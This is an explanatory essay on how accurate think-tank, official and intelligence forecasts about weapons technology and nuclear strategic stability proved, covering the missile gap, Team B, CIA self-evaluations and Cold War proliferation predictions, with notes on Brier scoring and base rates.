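# How accurate were think-tank forecasts about technology and strategic stability?

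## What these forecasts claim and how to score them

Forecasts about technology and strategic stability predict how new weapons will affect the chance of war between nuclear-armed countries. Think tanks, official commissions, university scholars and intelligence agencies have produced them since the 1950s, first about long-range missiles and the spread of nuclear weapons, later about missile defence, precision weapons, cyber attack and artificial intelligence. Governments have chosen weapons and negotiated treaties with these predictions in mind, but few people have checked how they turned out. Tracy writes in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026), a study of how new Russian missiles and bombs performed in Ukraine, that predictions about emerging weapons are "rarely held to account".

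### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles in underground silos. If A bombs B's cities, B fires back and destroys A's cities, so A has no reason to start. But A could attack B's silos instead. Strategists call this counterforce, meaning an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it destroyed all of B's missiles, B could not retaliate. Deterring A therefore depends on B's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

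Wohlstetter (1958) based his forecast in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* on the difference between owning nuclear weapons and being able to retaliate with them. He worked at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, and he thought most commentators had confused the two. One journalist had written that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. He listed survival as one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to operate affordably and safely in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters the enemy has built.

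Technology can affect stability by changing how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, and either side needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, A would use up its whole force to destroy half of B's, which makes a first strike pointless. If each carries ten, A can destroy all 100 of B's silos with 20 missiles, and B can do the same to A. Engineers built such missiles during the Cold War, and their warheads are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, points out that MIRVs are less dangerous on submarines, because an enemy that cannot find a submarine cannot destroy it first.

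Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals are deterred and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use, a definition nearly identical to the one in Trinkunas and Lin's *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). It includes crisis stability, which concerns incentives to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, which concerns incentives to build more or new weapons. The ten-warhead missile reduces both. In a crisis, A's leaders may fear losing their force if they wait, and they know B's leaders have the same fear. Over several years, B may dig more silos or buy submarines, and A may do the same.

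Many writers use the term more loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports three usages that the US arms negotiator Edward Warner had noticed, ranging from the narrow one above, through the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, to peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine plainly broke stability in the harmonious-relations sense but not in the narrow one, so a forecaster who never said which sense they meant can claim the war as a success or ignore it. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union used a narrow definition, the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2019).

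### Who makes the forecasts

The early forecasters were a small group close to power. Wohlstetter's colleagues at RAND worked alongside official panels such as the Gaither Committee, which reported in 1957, and academics such as the economist Thomas Schelling, who set out the theory of crisis stability in 1960. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that many members of the incoming Kennedy administration had come from RAND or the universities around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their forecasts could therefore change the events they predicted, which makes the forecasts harder to score.

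Intelligence estimates serve as a benchmark for think-tank forecasts. The best known is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. NIEs are dated and often make specific claims, and the government has declassified enough of them for outsiders to study. Friedman and Zeckhauser, two scholars of intelligence, drew on nearly 400 in a 2012 article. Many NIEs concern facts at the time of writing, such as how many missiles a rival has, which can be checked once archives open. The agencies also had secret sources, and outside analysts could go wrong without them. Wohlstetter gives the example of the Nobel physicist Patrick Blackett, who wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely, when such a warhead was already a secret American project.

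US intelligence estimates are an imperfect yardstick because the agencies had never systematically measured their accuracy, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) report in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for National Intelligence Estimates from 1952 to 1967, thought the question of how accurate they were "almost impossible to answer". Officials preferred to have colleagues critique a report after the fact. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, warn against relying on such critiques, because experts in other complex fields who judged themselves only by critical review often drew lessons that measurement showed to be wrong.

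### Four claims in one forecast

A sentence like "hypersonic missiles will undermine deterrence" looks like one prediction. It contains four, and each can fail separately:

1. The device exists: somebody builds it and fields it in time.
2. It performs as claimed.
3. Rivals acquire it or respond to it in the way predicted.
4. Deterrence changes as predicted.

Chyba's example of the aircraft carrier shows that predicting a technology's existence can be very different from predicting its effect. The British navy introduced the carrier in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for battleships. The Japanese and American navies built carriers in numbers and used them to change sea power. A 1917 forecast that carriers would exist, and nothing more, would have been correct but of little use to an admiral.

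The evidence of error is clearest for forecasts of performance. Wohlstetter reported that colleagues had checked old claims about the dates, costs and performance of missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost always optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. Tracy compared expectations with performance for four Russian weapons first used in Ukraine (the Kinzhal and Tsirkon hypersonic missiles, the Oreshnik ballistic missile and the UMPK glide bomb) and found that some had been overestimated and others underestimated. Four weapons from one war is a small sample. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026) gives several reasons to expect optimistic errors about one's own side's weapons, including the "can-do" culture of the US military and programme managers who shade their projections to win funding.

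If a forecaster is 70 per cent sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Readers who find every step plausible tend to miss this. The calculation assumes that each step requires the one before, which isn't always true. A weapon that works badly may still frighten a rival into a dangerous response, as Acton argues about precision weapons and missile defences. He also gives an example in which fear led to a dangerous response without any new weapon. In early 1962 Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and the news helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

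### How to score

A claim is checkable if a clairvoyant who could see the future could say whether it came true without asking what the words meant. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, apply this "clairvoyance test" to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion behind the declaration, within 5, 10 or 25 years, rather than whether it would "go nuclear". A checkable claim also needs a date. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a prediction that Syria's ruler would "likely be deposed from power soon". People could disagree about when "soon" ended, but "by 31 December 2015" would have made the deadline clear.

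The Brier score for forecasts of this sort is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives an event a probability of 70 per cent, the forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, if it does not.

If seven of ten claims come true, an analyst who gave each of them 70 per cent averages 0.21. An overconfident analyst who gave each 95 per cent averages about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every claim 50 per cent. To get the best expected score, an analyst has to report the probability they actually believe.

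The analyst who said 70 per cent was well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A meteorologist who predicts a 10 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Raw scores also can't be compared between subjects, because the best possible average differs. It is 0.25 for tosses of a fair coin and about 0.071 for guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace (Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077, which is the chance of an ace, not the score). Someone forecasting rare events will therefore look much more accurate than someone forecasting coin tosses.

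The remedy is to compare each forecaster with a simple rule for the same question. One such rule uses the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, as a starting estimate. An even simpler one is to assume that little will change. These rules are harder to beat than they sound. In the best-known test, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics from 284 experts. The experts usually lost to simple extrapolation, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists overconfidence among the other findings. Tetlock has since complained that people exaggerate how badly the experts did. The study found that specialists struggled to beat informed outsiders, and that accuracy fell as the horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to) grew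 longer.

For new weapons, the base rate depends on which past events one counts. Many weapons programmes have had promised delivery dates, which gives a usable base rate for on-time delivery. But so few new technologies, if any, have overturned nuclear deterrence that counting them gives hardly any guidance.

A forecast of "little changes" also gives no warning of the changes that do occur. Scoring published predictions cannot reveal these false negatives, developments that happened but were not forecast, because there is no prediction to score. Finding them requires starting with what happened and searching backwards. Tracy cites small drones in Ukraine as a recent false negative. Intelligence agencies know this problem well, since their critics blame them for both false alarms and misses, as Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*.

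### Forecasts that resist scoring

Much of the literature on deterrence consists of conditional forecasts, such as "if war breaks out, the losing side will resort to nuclear weapons". If the condition never occurs, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. One can at most check its premises or look at a smaller crisis in which something like the condition did occur.

Other forecasts may prevent what they warn of. Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst for thirty years, observes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that successful warnings tend to go unnoticed because people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. She is right, but forecasters who were simply mistaken can also claim that their warnings worked. Crediting a warning with prevention requires evidence that the danger was real and that somebody acted because of the warning.

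Scenarios describe possible futures, sometimes with probabilities. A scenario without a probability is compatible with any outcome, because it claims only that something could happen. The practical approach is to score the factual claims in it and check whether the set of scenarios included what happened. Delphi studies, which poll experts in repeated anonymous rounds, more often produce a number or a date. Wargames, in which people play the sides in a conflict, seldom do.

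Wohlstetter's famous paper runs into all of these difficulties. He wrote that at critical junctures in the 1960s "we may not have the power to deter attack", and that the outcome would depend on American choices about how to base and protect the bombers and missiles. No attack came. Schelling said the paper deeply influenced his thinking, and Gavin traces decisions such as keeping some armed bombers in the air to the work of Schelling and his circle. The warning may therefore have worked, or the Soviet leaders may never have had the means or the wish to attack, in which case Wohlstetter overstated the danger. His "may" is consistent with either explanation. However, his premise that Soviet forces would soon be able to launch a large attack with little warning can be tested against records.

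### What eight quiet decades show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this is weaker evidence against pessimistic forecasts than most people expect.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at 10 per cent a decade and another puts it at 1 per cent. If the decades are independent, the chance of eight in a row without nuclear war is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, if the first expert is right, and 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, if the second is. Dividing 0.43 by 0.92 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. Someone who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right should now give the first expert odds of 0.47 to 1, or a probability of about 32 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war have therefore only about halved the odds. Reducing them to 1 to 20 would take about 320 years in total.

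The Brier score does no better at separating the two. Over the eight quiet decades, the pessimist averages 0.01 and the optimist 0.0001, both excellent scores. Had war come in the eighth decade, they would have averaged about 0.11 and 0.12. Yet their forecasts imply very different long-term risks. Ten per cent a decade is close to a constant 1 per cent a year, which Tetlock and colleagues calculate compounds to 63.4 per cent over a century. At 1 per cent a decade, the figure is under 10 per cent.

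Eight decades without war count heavily against extreme claims. If war were as likely as not in every decade, the chance of eight passing without one would be about 0.4 per cent, so the odds on that view, relative to the optimist's, should have fallen more than two-hundredfold. The absence of war barely lowers the odds on a moderately pessimistic view.

Better evidence has to come from events that happen more often than nuclear war. Acton's definition of stability helps because it covers any change a state makes to its nuclear forces out of fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and such changes leave evidence. China put its nuclear forces on alert on 18 October 1969, fearing a Soviet strike. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close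 to the East Coast. The record should also include accidents. Trinkunas and Lin recount that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base in Minnesota set off alerts across the region, and at an airfield in Wisconsin the alarm wrongly signaled the start of a war. An officer caught the mistake before the nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

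## The missile gap and estimates of Soviet forces

Wohlstetter's warning grew out of years of RAND work on air bases. In the early 1950s he and his colleagues studied where the US Air Force should keep its bombers and concluded that a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground. They were considering an attack by Soviet bombers, which would take hours to arrive. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 kilometres, takes about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October.

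The Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts led by H. Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND, reported to President Eisenhower in November. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might have ICBMs that would leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable. It recommended that the Air Force spread its bombers over more bases, shelter them and keep some ready to take off within minutes. It also called for 600 American ICBMs instead of the planned 80. Wohlstetter made a similar argument publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959.

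In December 1957 the US intelligence agencies expected a Soviet ICBM to have a reliability of about 50 per cent and a median miss distance of 5 nautical miles, meaning that half the arriving warheads would land within that distance of the target. If a warhead wrecks parked bombers anywhere inside that distance, each missile has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, chance of destroying the bombers at a base. Eight missiles have a 90 per cent chance, since 1 − 0.75⁸ is about 0.90, so attacking forty bases at those odds would take 320 missiles.

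If the target is in a concrete silo that a warhead can destroy only from within 1 nautical mile, each warhead that arrives has a 2.7 per cent chance of destroying it. This follows from the usual formula for scattered shots, 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²), where r is the lethal distance and c the median miss. The attacker then needs nearly 170 missiles for the same confidence against one silo. Analysts therefore had to judge the number of Soviet missiles together with the protection of American forces.

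### Up to 500 missiles, and four

In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special NIE, the agencies expected a first Soviet capability, defined as 10 prototype missiles with trained crews at finished sites, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union "could probably" have 100 missiles about a year after that first capability and 500 two or at most three years after it, which means between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* shortens this to "up to 500 by mid-1961" and gives the actual figure for 1961 as four.

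The agencies wrote that they believed the Soviet Union would seek a substantial ICBM capability "as rapidly as possible", and they had defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. This makes the estimate a forecast of what Soviet leaders would order, even though "could probably" can be read as describing only what Soviet factories were able to do. The forecast was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

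The agencies had very little evidence for the new estimate. Analysts knew of only four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had carried satellites, and the Joint Staff's intelligence chief objected that a real ICBM test programme had not yet begun. The agencies' forecasts before Sputnik were more accurate. From October 1954 to March 1957 they expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, and the first handful entered service in 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing from the week of the new estimate, records that the expected date was moved up to 1958–59.

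The overestimates continued for almost four years. In August 1960 the agencies projected up to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence, whose estimates were always the highest, projected up to 1,150 by mid-1965. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. Army and Navy intelligence had given much lower estimates throughout, and these were closer to the actual number.

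Garthoff, who worked on such estimates at the CIA, blames the overestimates on poor information and a habit of preferring the worst case. Estimators reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the US to build more forces than it needed. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out ICBMs like sausages. Analysts also filled gaps in their information with American examples. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), they used the capacity of US industry to predict that the Soviets would produce up to 500 missiles a year.

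Analysts drew opposite conclusions from a long pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958–59. Air Force analysts thought it meant that the missile worked and was being deployed. CIA, Army and Navy analysts suspected unsolved problems, and they were right. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that by late 1959 he and his colleagues were convinced there was no crash programme. Satellite photographs ended the argument in 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a few of their bulky first ICBMs and were waiting for a better model.

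### Forecasts that were too low

In 1949, by contrast, the CIA had underestimated Soviet progress. That July it judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949. Within a year CIA analysts had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, crediting the Soviet Union with 25 available bombs when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

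Even during the missile gap, American estimates were too low for missiles aimed at Europe. In 1960 the agencies thought the Soviet Union would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. It built 709. This underestimate of about 460 was nearly as large as the August 1960 overestimate of ICBMs, which was about 490. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) argued that the Americans had Soviet priorities backwards because they thought mainly about threats to themselves.

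After 1961 the agencies cut their ICBM forecasts, and they cut too far. Garthoff's review gives the figures for these and other forecasts:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700–800 | about 150, plus 50 tankers |
| ICBMs, December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range launchers, 1960 | 250 | 709 by mid-1964 |
| ICBMs, October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
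| ICBMs, October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| Anti-missile launchers, late 1960s | up to 7,000 | no more than 100 |

Forecasts in the 1960s were low because analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles for a satisfactory deterrent and would not try to match the United States. Garthoff finds this belief hard to understand, because the United States also said it wanted only to deter and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development* adds that estimators failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

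Critics of the arms race commonly held that US officials invariably overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. To measure the error in official forecasts, Wohlstetter went through the Posture Statements from 1962 to 1972, the annual reports in which the Secretary of Defense justified the budget to Congress. He collected every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972, leaving out short-term forecasts that counted launchers already under construction. He preferred the Posture Statements to the NIEs because the secretaries gave precise ranges and used them to defend actual programmes.

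Wohlstetter found 51 predictions. The second half of his study, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), reported that the Soviet deployment exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. On average, the Soviets added at least twice as many missiles as expected. In February 1962, for instance, the secretary of defense predicted between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. Garthoff puts the actual number at nearly 700.

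The NIEs that Garthoff reviews confirm Wohlstetter's finding about Soviet launchers in the 1960s, contrary to a critic in The New York Review of Books who objected that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the official worst case. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied to Wohlstetter in *Foreign Policy* in 1975, in an exchange that the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* revisits. Warnke compared the two superpowers to apes on a treadmill and urged the United States to try restraint. His argument was about policy and did not refute Wohlstetter's count.

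The count has two weaknesses as a measure of American forecasting in general. It begins just after the missile gap closed, so it omits the largest overestimates. The 51 predictions are also not independent, because each year's forecast repeated much of the last one and nearly all concerned the same Soviet build-up. They show that officials badly misjudged one decade, but not that they had a permanent tendency to underestimate.

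Estimates of Soviet anti-missile defences erred in the opposite direction in the same decade. The figure of 7,000 launchers described a possible Soviet deployment, not an expected one, and the 1972 treaty on such defences, with its 1974 protocol, later limited the Soviet Union to 100 launchers at one site. Even so, an internal review of February 1976, which Garthoff reprints, found that the estimators had overrated Soviet willingness to build defences beyond Moscow. They had correctly identified the system's weaknesses, but they remembered that the Soviet Union had paid for flawed air defences before.

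Wohlstetter also disputed the idea that overestimating a threat leads to overreaction. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had cited the expected growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason not to build a large missile defence, because the Soviets could overwhelm it. A government that expects a larger threat may conclude that a response is futile.

### Team B and the CIA's review of itself

By the mid-1970s, the forecasts that had been too low were causing new alarm. Some of President Ford's intelligence advisers thought the NIEs still underestimated the Soviet threat, and in 1976 George Bush, then CIA director, let a panel of outside critics use the same secret material to write a rival estimate. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, known as Team B.

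Team B's starting point was fair, since the internal review of February 1976 had already concluded that estimates from the mid and late 1960s failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build large forces. Team B went much further. In the text reproduced in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), its members complained that NIEs "ignore the political utility of nuclear forces". They predicted that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

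Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He had worked in the office that Team B's members were attacking, but several of his examples are simple counts. Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and there were 235. It expected a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It saw no sign that the civilian economy would restrain the Soviet build-up, but the CIA later calculated that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Team B also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous, so no observation could have corrected its view.

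The official estimators made one of Team B's most important mistakes on their own when they overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs, after missile tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected. They predicted that American missile silos would be vulnerable by 1980–81. Politicians called this the "window of vulnerability". In 1984 the analysts revised the accuracy figures, and the next estimate moved the date to the early 1990s.

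In April 1989 CIA analysts evaluated two decades of their own forecasts. Of 17 Soviet weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, 10 arrived later than predicted, six on time and one earlier. If late and early arrivals had been equally likely among the 11 errors, the chance of at least 10 being late would have been about 0.6 per cent, so the forecasts were biased towards predicting deployment too early.

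The agencies also overestimated how quickly the new weapons would spread through the Soviet force. In 1975 they projected that the Soviets would replace over 90 per cent of their missiles and bombers by 1985, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 per cent. Every NIE from 1974 to 1986 overestimated the pace of replacement, even in projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort.

The evaluators gave three reasons for the early dates. Analysts had misunderstood Soviet military requirements, Moscow had slowed some programmes to comply with arms control agreements, and other programmes had run into serious technical trouble. Analysts had based their forecasts of the pace of deployment on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, which the Soviets never matched again. The agencies had noticed that build-up late and then extrapolated it for too long.

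Some successes were partly luck. The agencies' ranges for the total number of Soviet warheads between 1970 and 1977 contained the true figure, but in the mid-1970s this was because two errors cancelled out. Analysts expected about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviets installed, and they overestimated how fast new missiles would arrive. The evaluators recommended comparing each new forecast with all those of the previous ten years, since small annual corrections can add up to a large change without being noticed. For example, in 1972 the agencies expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, and they kept moving the date back until the bomber appeared in 1988.

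### Did the principle outlast the missile count?

The case for alarm in 1959 combined the claim that the Soviet Union would soon have many ICBMs with the claim that a concentrated, unprotected force invites attack. That February, *Air Force* magazine coupled the ratio of Soviet to American missiles with Wohlstetter's argument about surviving a first blow. Wohlstetter kept the two claims further apart. He later wrote that he had opposed judging forces by bomber or missile gaps both before and after Sputnik. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) asked whether deterrence would be stable even if both sides had large numbers of protected missiles, a question that does not depend on a Soviet lead.

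The principle therefore still held after the estimates of Soviet forces collapsed, but it was no longer urgent. An exposed force is in danger only if an enemy has enough weapons to exploit that weakness. By the arithmetic above, four Soviet missiles aimed at four different bases would on average have destroyed one of them. Wohlstetter's warning about the 1960s depended on a large Soviet force, which did not exist in the first years of the decade.

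American protective measures can't explain why no attack came in 1961, because most of the hardened silos weren't ready and the first missile submarine had begun its patrols only in late 1960. Better explanations are that the Soviet Union had too few missiles and that its leaders may never have wanted to attack. By mid-1969, when the Soviet Union had 858 ICBMs, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and a fleet of missile submarines. Before the silos were ready, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* had predicted that the planned sites would steeply raise the number of ICBMs the Soviets needed. Wohlstetter's principle can't be tested in the case for which he stated it, because an exposed American force never faced a large Soviet one.

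The Soviet side offers a limited test of the principle. Around 1961 the Soviet force was the exposed one, with a handful of ICBMs and some 150 heavy bombers against a much stronger opponent. US officials examined a first strike during that year's Berlin crisis but did not carry it out. This counts against the principle if it means that exposure leads to attack, but the American plan and Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba support it if it means that exposure tempts one side and frightens the other. In late 1960 Air Force intelligence had warned of a critical 24 months in which Moscow might press its advantage. The Cuban crisis came within that period, but it arose from Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down.

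The window of vulnerability offers less of a test, because Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to create it. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that even with accurate missiles, Soviet leaders could not have been sure an attack would work and would still have faced the rest of the American arsenal. Estimators had already made the point about the rest of the arsenal in the 1970s, and a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft repeated it in 1983. In December 1980 the US military intelligence chiefs wrote that Soviet leaders were confident the balance had shifted in their favour. But the following year Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert against a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO.

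## How many countries would get nuclear weapons

Many early forecasters didn't ask whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, which was the main question for most countries other than the Soviet Union. In June 1957, when the US intelligence agencies wrote their first National Intelligence Estimate on the spread of nuclear weapons, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them. France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea now have them too, for a total of nine. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory back to Russia.

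### The lists of suspects

The 1957 analysts were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would get nuclear weapons over the next decade, according to *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a National Security Archive guide to the declassified documents. France, China and Israel did so by 1967, as the analysts had predicted in general terms, but their ranking of the candidates was wrong. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of six decades of such forecasts, they thought Canada, France and Sweden could build weapons without help. They placed China and Israel near the bottom, as countries that would need major foreign assistance to have even one weapon within ten years. China then got assistance from the Soviet Union, and Israel got it from France.

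After France's first test in February 1960, officials and scholars began to speak of the "Nth country" problem, because nobody knew how many more countries would build nuclear weapons. That year the National Planning Association, a private American research group, published a study that ranked countries by their industry and technology. It found that 12 countries could each make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Another 14 had some of what they needed but lacked either trained people or money. Only four of those 26 countries ever built a bomb (France, China, India and South Africa), and Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were not among the 26.

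President Kennedy made the most famous forecast in March 1963, when he warned publicly that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (Lavoy 2004, *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*). A month earlier, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a secret memorandum naming eight countries that might acquire them by 1973, with many more to follow as costs fell. In June, by contrast, the intelligence agencies told the government that "there will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons" over the next ten years.

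| Forecast | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries able to build weapons within five years | France and China did; India tested in 1974 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight countries might have weapons by 1973 | China and Israel did; India and South Africa followed later |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | About seven, counting India |
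| NIE, June 1963 | No widespread proliferation within ten years | Two new nuclear states, China and Israel |
| Leonard Beaton, a British writer, 1966 | 24 named countries could join by 1995 | Pakistan and South Africa did |
| CIA study, 1975 | Ten countries with the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa built weapons |

Yusuf concludes that forecasters consistently expected too many nuclear states, and that independent experts exaggerated more than the intelligence agencies did. He thinks the agencies became just as pessimistic after China's first test in October 1964. The CIA's 1975 study supports this, since its author saw no hope of preventing further spread, but the 1966 NIE does not, because it named only India as likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years.

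Yusuf also finds that every country that eventually got the bomb had appeared on lists of suspects. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because forecasters who name two dozen countries will usually include the right ones. The finding may also be overstated, since North Korea does not appear on any of the Cold War lists he sets out. Forecasters in the 1970s worried about South Korea, Taiwan and Japan instead.

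Even when analysts had the right country, they often had the wrong date. In 1960 they correctly estimated that China could test a bomb between 1962 and 1964, but in 1962 they decided that the test might slip several years beyond 1963. They also expected a plutonium bomb. China used enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected it to have before 1966. For India, their forecast was too early. Days after the Chinese test, they gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons "within the next few years", but India did not test a device until 1974 and did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, when hardly anyone still expected it to.

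### Ability mistaken for intention

The long lists mostly recorded which countries could build a bomb. Reading them as forecasts meant assuming that countries able to build one would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, made that assumption explicit in 1960 when he wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. He was generalising from four countries and had missed Canada, which had not built a bomb even though Beaton and the science writer John Maddox estimated in 1962 that it had been able to since 1957.

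Beaton and Maddox listed ten countries, giving the date each would be able to build a bomb and, separately, its attitude to doing so. They counted only China and West Germany as leaning towards nuclear weapons, and expected capable countries such as Sweden and Canada to continue abstaining. They were wrong about India and Israel but right about most of the others. The Chinese test then changed Beaton's mind, and four years later he produced the list of 24.

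McNamara's memorandum also had a column for motivation, which Lavoy reprints. He rated motivation as high for France and China and moderate to high for Israel and Egypt. France, China and Israel got nuclear weapons. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and China for some, and both refused. Of the 15 other countries in the table, only India built a bomb, and McNamara had written that its low motivation depended on what China did. Anyone who read that column would have expected a handful of new nuclear states. Kennedy's public warning left out the differences in motivation, and outside experts became more alarmed.

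Even in hindsight, a count of countries able to build nuclear weapons is easily mistaken for a forecast of how many will. The June 1963 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) listed eight countries, besides France, with the means to build an operational nuclear force within a decade, but rated most of them unlikely to try. Yusuf nevertheless writes that the NIE repeated McNamara's forecast.

### A country-by-country score

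The agencies look much better when each judgement about each country is scored separately. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) scored US intelligence assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. A typical assessment might be that Sweden would probably start a weapons programme. Miller gave each assessment a probability and compared it with historians' dates for when countries pursued nuclear weapons. He counted an assessment as correct if its probability was above 50 per cent and the event happened by the deadline, or if its probability was below 50 per cent and the event did not happen by then. Where the analysts gave no deadline, he allowed ten years.

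Miller dropped 54 assessments because words such as "could", "might" and "possibly" made them impossible to check. The analysts got close to 80 per cent of the remaining 199 right. Their accuracy rose abruptly, from 39 per cent in 1957 and 56 per cent in 1958 to 92 per cent in 1960, and stayed above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963, according to Miller's online appendix.

Counts in the appendix also allow the analysts to be compared with a simple rule of always predicting that a country will not pursue the bomb. In 1957–58 the analysts were right 49 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 58 per cent of the time. In 1960–66 the analysts were right 87 per cent of the time, and the rule would have scored 64 per cent. The analysts were also badly overconfident in 1957–58, when six of the 14 judgements they stated as certainties came true. In the 1960s, 29 of 31 did.

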